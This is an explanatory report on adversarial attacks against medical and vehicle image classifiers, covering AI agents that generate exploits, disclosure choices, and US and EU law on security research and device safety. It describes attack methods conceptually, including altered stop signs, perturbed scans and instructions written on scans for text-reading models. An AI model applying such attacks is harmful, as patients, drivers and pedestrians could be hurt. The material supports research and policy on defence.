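Defenders can use the same agents to test their products. The results of *AutoAdvExBench* weaken Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate an adaptive attack. A supplier could run an agent against its own defence for a few dollars, and the hospital could ask to see the results. A successful attack would be good evidence against the product, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because the agent might have been unable to run the code.

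In ordinary software, AI agents can also repair flaws. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set agents against each other in a contest where each side attacked the other's systems and protected its own. The defending agents patched flaws in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. The defenders' advantage disappeared when the researchers judged the defence under realistic operational constraints.

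A patch may also fail against the next attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) therefore has agents attack a system again after another agent repairs it. Attackers have also become more capable. In *ExploitGym* (2026) tests with the usual protections switched off and a two-hour limit per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 flaws into working exploits and GPT-5.5 turned 120. Switching the protections on lowered the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

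Happe and colleagues expect hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, although defenders without expert staff may benefit later. They argue that attacking already costs less than defending, and that agents reduce the skill an attacker needs. Model providers can refuse harmful requests, but this offers less protection as people get better small models to run on their own computers.

Agents can't patch an image classifier the way they patch ordinary software, so they would help its defenders more by checking the surrounding system, for example for ways an attacker could alter scans on the hospital's network.

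### Insight and ready-made tools

A research team doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish basic insights from detailed results, code, trained models and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people. Applied to attacks on images, their distinction looks like this:

| What researchers release | Attackers it helps most | What defenders can do with it |
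|---|---|---|
| The finding that a kind of product is vulnerable | Specialists who had not considered that target | Keep a human check or ask for better evidence |
| A full description of a new method | Skilled programmers | Design and test defences |
| Working code | People who can run programs but not write them | Test their own products |
| A finished pattern for a named product | Almost anyone | Repair the product, if they make it |

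The finding alone is often enough for a hospital or a regulator, while most of the extra help to unskilled attackers comes from the code and the finished pattern. The simple model can represent this. Suppose that a tool multiplies the number of people able to attack by m. Publishing it then lowers harm only when

m · (1 − s · c) < k

With k = 0.9 and m = 2, s·c must exceed 0.55. A fix that prevents half the harm reaches only 0.5, even if every system receives it. That fix was enough when publication only informed people who already had the skill.

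There are also good arguments for releasing attack tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges that criminals could misuse its attack algorithm, but says that without capable public tools, developers will go on trusting defences that don't work. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, looked strong until Tramèr and colleagues attacked it properly.

Tools for standard attacks on image classifiers are largely public already. Dheekonda and colleagues list Microsoft's Counterfit and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the existing collections for testing such models. Withholding another implementation of PGD would inconvenience students and product testers more than criminals. A team that wants to limit misuse can do more by withholding material that isn't already available, such as a substitute model trained to imitate one insurer's classifier, or the file for printing a sign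 that a particular car misreads.

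## Rules for testing, reporting and fixing weaknesses

Before researchers can decide what to publish, they have to test a product without breaking the law or endangering anyone. Someone then has to receive their report, and someone has to fix the product. Legislators wrote most of the rules for these steps for ordinary software, and it is often unclear how they apply to a trained model.

### Copyright and locked software

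In the United States, copyright law can be the first obstacle for researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A researcher who broke the encryption on a car's computer to study its sign-recognition model could violate this law even if they owned the car.

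Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) describes an early exemption for security research, which covered consumer devices, cars and implanted medical devices. The current rule from the U.S. Copyright Office is broader. It covers any device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, and any computer or network whose owner or operator has authorised the research. The researcher must also meet these conditions:

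- They access the program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- They work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- They use the results primarily to make that class of device, or its users, safer.
- They do not use or keep the results in a way that helps anyone infringe copyright.

Someone who buys a retinal camera may therefore bypass its encryption to look for flaws in its software. An insurer's classifier runs on the insurer's own computers, so a researcher would need the insurer's permission to test it. The exemption applies to "computer programs", and the rule does not specify whether that includes the file of model parameters that a white-box attacker needs.

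Researchers can test many physical attacks without circumventing anything. Wang and colleagues, for example, drove commercial cars past altered signs and watched the dashboard.

The present exemption lasts until October 2027. Matt Blaze, who published the master-key attack, and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin asked for its renewal in August 2026. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, they report that software makers still threaten to sue researchers and have also threatened journalists who cover the research. Their own examples concern voting machines and so are only indirect evidence about cars and hospitals.

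According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewal would protect security researchers until October 2030. The medical device exemption drew serious opposition and now has to go through the full procedure, with comments accepted until March 2027. A federal appeals court had upheld that exemption shortly before, as Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026) reports.

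Even if the repair exemption survives, it would help hospitals little against adversarial examples. It defines repair as returning a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. A hospital that retrained a device's model to resist attacks would probably be doing more than that. The equivalent exemption for vehicles allows lawful modification as well as repair.

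Researchers who study the outputs of generative AI asked for a separate exemption from section 1201 but did not get one. They wanted to test for outputs that were biased, sexually explicit or in breach of copyright, and feared that the section forbade them to get around safeguards such as account checks. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the Register of Copyrights concluded that their difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not have solved them.

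In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the part of this decision clarifying that common techniques for such research do not violate section 1201. This helps researchers who want to test whether a chatbot follows instructions hidden in a scan, but the company that runs the chatbot can still close their accounts.

### Computer crime and lawsuits

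The copyright exemption is not a defence under other laws. The most important is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research closely follows the one in the copyright rule. Looking for flaws to extort a device's owner does not qualify, according to Legal News (2022). Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go against the specialists' advice.

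Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains that this protection does not extend to civil claims, so a company can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors would not charge. The Justice Department could also change the policy without a vote in Congress.

It is uncertain whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to adversarial examples. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that prosecutors could treat a sticker on a stop sign as "code" transmitted to a car, which legally counts as a computer. They made the same argument about an image altered to make a bank's software misread a cheque, and expected prosecutors to add a charge of wire fraud. By that reasoning, a researcher who tested an insurer by attaching an altered photograph to a real claim would run a much greater legal risk than one who attacked a substitute model.

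Companies can remove much of this uncertainty by authorising tests in advance. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who test their security, introduced a standard form of permission for good-faith research on AI. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for companies and researchers. Adoption is voluntary, so the framework does not protect researchers from a carmaker or hospital supplier that has not adopted it.

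### Tests that involve other people

A legal test can still be dangerous or unfair to the people involved. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on hats, clothing and glasses that stop cameras from detecting or recognising the wearer. None discussed consent procedures or formal approval, although US law requires researchers who study people to consult an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the ethics of such research.

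Six of the papers reported how many people tried the attack, from one to ten. Only one discussed possible harm to them. Its researchers limited the number of volunteers because the attack shone infrared light at the face. Albert and colleagues suggest that many teams tested on themselves or friends and did not think of these testers as research subjects.

The survey left out attacks on objects such as stop signs, so its results do not show how teams run road tests. Consent is harder to get on a public road than from a volunteer who wears a hat, because researchers cannot ask every driver and pedestrian who might pass an altered sign. Researchers have often avoided this problem by testing away from public roads. Eykholt and colleagues used a straight track, and Wang and colleagues used the empty roof of a car park.

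Such sites protect the public, but the results can be less realistic because the cars may have to move very slowly, as they did on the roof. A closed track that allows normal speeds would protect the public and keep the results realistic, but it would cost more.

Experiments on attacks against medical AI mostly use existing collections of images. Albert and colleagues point out that research on public datasets often escapes ethical review. The danger to the patients in those datasets is small if the researchers alter only copies and keep identities private. A test on a working hospital's network, like the one Mirsky and colleagues carried out on a CT scanner, is more dangerous because an altered scan could enter a patient's record, and the team has to make sure that none does.

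Even if an institutional review board (IRB) reviewed the study, it would not settle whether to publish the attack. When assessing risks, boards are told by the US rules for research on human subjects to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A board can therefore protect the volunteers in an experiment, but it has no duty to protect a patient whom a reader of the paper might harm later.

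### Who should receive the report

A report about a flaw in ordinary software goes to the company that maintains it, but it can be hard to tell who should receive a report about a trained model. Siva Kumar and colleagues imagine a drone company that takes a model from academic researchers, converts it to different software and runs it on a commercial cloud service. If the drone misreads its surroundings and injures someone, it is unclear who is liable. It would also have been unclear whom to warn about the weakness beforehand.

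A report of a weakness in a medical product is usually most useful to the company that sells it, even if the weakness came from a pretrained network that someone else built. The seller may be unable to remove the weakness, but it can warn its customers, restrict how files reach the model or advise clinicians to check certain results. The network's developer may not know who uses it. Hospitals also need to know about the weakness, because a human check may be the only protection for some time.

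The recipient must then decide how urgent the report is. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest adapting DREAD, a checklist from software security. It rates an attack by the damage it could do, how reliably it works, how easily someone could carry it out, how many users it affects and how easily an attacker could discover it. A pixel attack on stored scans might rate high for reliability but low for ease, because the attacker needs access to the files. A few words printed on an image would rate much higher for ease. A company that looked only at the success rate in a paper would miss this difference in ease.

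### Two choices about what to release

Finlayson and colleagues published the code for their 2018 attacks on medical classifiers. They had built the target models themselves, so they had no supplier to warn, and the PGD method was already public. The code let other people check the results and test their own models, but it also made the attack somewhat easier to copy. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in their 2019 article that modern software could fairly easily make such an attack a commodity.

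Wang and colleagues had more to conceal because they tested cars sold to the public. They told the companies and left the cars unnamed. In the slides from their conference talk, they also show five models and explain that they tested only four. They included the fifth to confuse anyone trying to work out which cars they used.

The decoy adds only a little protection. An attacker trying to identify the one car that the signs fooled would have a one in five chance of guessing correctly from the list alone, instead of one in four. They might improve their odds by looking up which of the five models recognise stop signs, since only two of the tested cars did. But they would still need a working sign, so withholding a printable design matters more than hiding the model's name.

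Anonymity also prevents owners of the vulnerable car from learning that they should watch more carefully for stop signs, and it prevents buyers from choosing a safer model. If the anonymity is permanent, the manufacturer doesn't face the pressure of a publication date. A research team could reduce these problems by telling a vehicle regulator in confidence which car is vulnerable.

Both teams made reasonable choices, given that only one of them had tested products in use.

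### What medical device makers must do

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices", medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that applies to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components and provide updates. For the most dangerous flaws, it must release an update as soon as possible, outside the usual schedule.

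Section 524B does not mention attacks on models, but its broad language about vulnerabilities could cover a classifier's sensitivity to perturbations. Its main remedy is an update, and no update removes that sensitivity completely. A company could still comply by adding protection around the model, such as a check that nobody has altered the image file.

The FDA addressed these attacks more directly in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft listed data poisoning and inputs altered to deceive a model among the threats for makers to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, however, and the draft set no minimum accuracy under attack. A maker could describe the threat, explain why it considered the risk acceptable and still sell a device that PGD defeats.

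Repairs can also take time because a significant change to an authorised device may need another FDA review. Makers can shorten the delay by asking the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes. Such a plan could cover retraining a model within set limits, but the maker would have to foresee the kind of change.

### What carmakers must do

UN Regulation 155 applies to cars sold in the European Union, Japan and some other countries, but not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to assess the cyber risks to each type of vehicle, monitor new attacks, respond to them within a reasonable time, and report at least once a year to the authority that approved the vehicle.

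The regulation lists many examples of threats, including attacks through wireless connections, software updates and diagnostic ports, but it does not list adversarial examples. An altered road sign reaches the car through a camera that is working as designed. A carmaker could treat the sign as a cyber threat, or treat the resulting error as an ordinary limit of the camera system and leave it out of its security reports.

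Carmakers commonly follow the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 when they assess such risks. Under the standard, the risk rating depends on how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. Feasibility depends on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. The rating can therefore change when researchers publish a printable attack pattern, even if the car stays the same.

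Another document, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly dangerous behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of an AI component. It is therefore relevant to misread signs, but a carmaker that tests only for errors in normal traffic might never try a pattern designed to make the AI misread a sign. Neither document is itself a law.

### The EU law that names adversarial examples

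Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

The words "where appropriate" leave a lot to judgement, and the article sets no minimum level of robustness. That may be sensible, because adversarial training can cause a model to make more errors in everyday use. A supplier could decide that signed image files and a clinician's review protect patients better than adversarial training would. But without a technical standard, two suppliers could do very different amounts of work and both claim to comply.

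None of these duties applied to high-risk systems at the end of 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 put many medical devices in this second group.

Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to cars and other vehicles that need approval under the EU's own vehicle rules. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under the Act to protect a sign-recognition model from adversarial examples, even though the danger to self-driving cars is one of the most common reasons researchers give for studying these examples.

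### Whether regulators should wait

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues asked whether health care should deal with adversarial examples early or wait until medical AI had settled down. They based the case for waiting on the early internet, whose designers kept the network simple and left many problems for users at its edges to solve when they arose. Jonathan Zittrain, who co-wrote the article, calls this approach the "procrastination principle".

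Acting early might prevent harm before unsafe systems become established, but it might also commit hospitals to the wrong threat model and to rules that slow down useful products. Finlayson and colleagues opposed withholding vulnerable algorithms until they became robust, because the algorithms could help millions of patients and were not close to being robust enough.

Later events support part of this argument. A regulator that acted in 2019 would probably have focused its test on tiny changes to pixels, since most research did. Suppliers might have accepted less accurate diagnoses to pass, and the test would have missed instructions written on a scan. Those became a serious problem only when hospitals and doctors could use models that read text.

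Internet users can deal with a problem later by installing a spam filter, but patients can't repair a hospital's software and pedestrians can't repair a passing car, so the comparison with the internet is weaker on this point. Hospitals also replace systems slowly, so a weakness that regulators don't address at first may remain for many years.

The best time to act therefore depends on the rule. Requirements to accept reports, keep records and protect image files remain useful when attacks change, while a requirement to resist one mathematical kind of perturbation can quickly become outdated. Finlayson and colleagues favoured a middle course, proposing to extend existing laboratory rules while research on robust models continued.

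Records would also help after an accident. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers did not build machine-learning systems with investigations in mind, and recommended logs, alerts and plans for responding to an attack. They added that courts had no accepted standard for deciding whether a maker had been negligent about adversarial examples. Article 15 may eventually help supply one in Europe, but only for the systems it covers.

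There seems to be no public case of a regulator ordering a recall or imposing a fine because of an adversarial example. Ordinary software flaws have had such consequences. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and in 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers. In both cases, a software update corrected a specific fault.

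However, a regulator doesn't have to prove an attack before acting on a dangerous error. California's freeway ban on Waymo followed unintentional errors. The state could respond in the same way if cars repeatedly failed to stop at stop signs with stickers on them, regardless of who put the stickers there or why.
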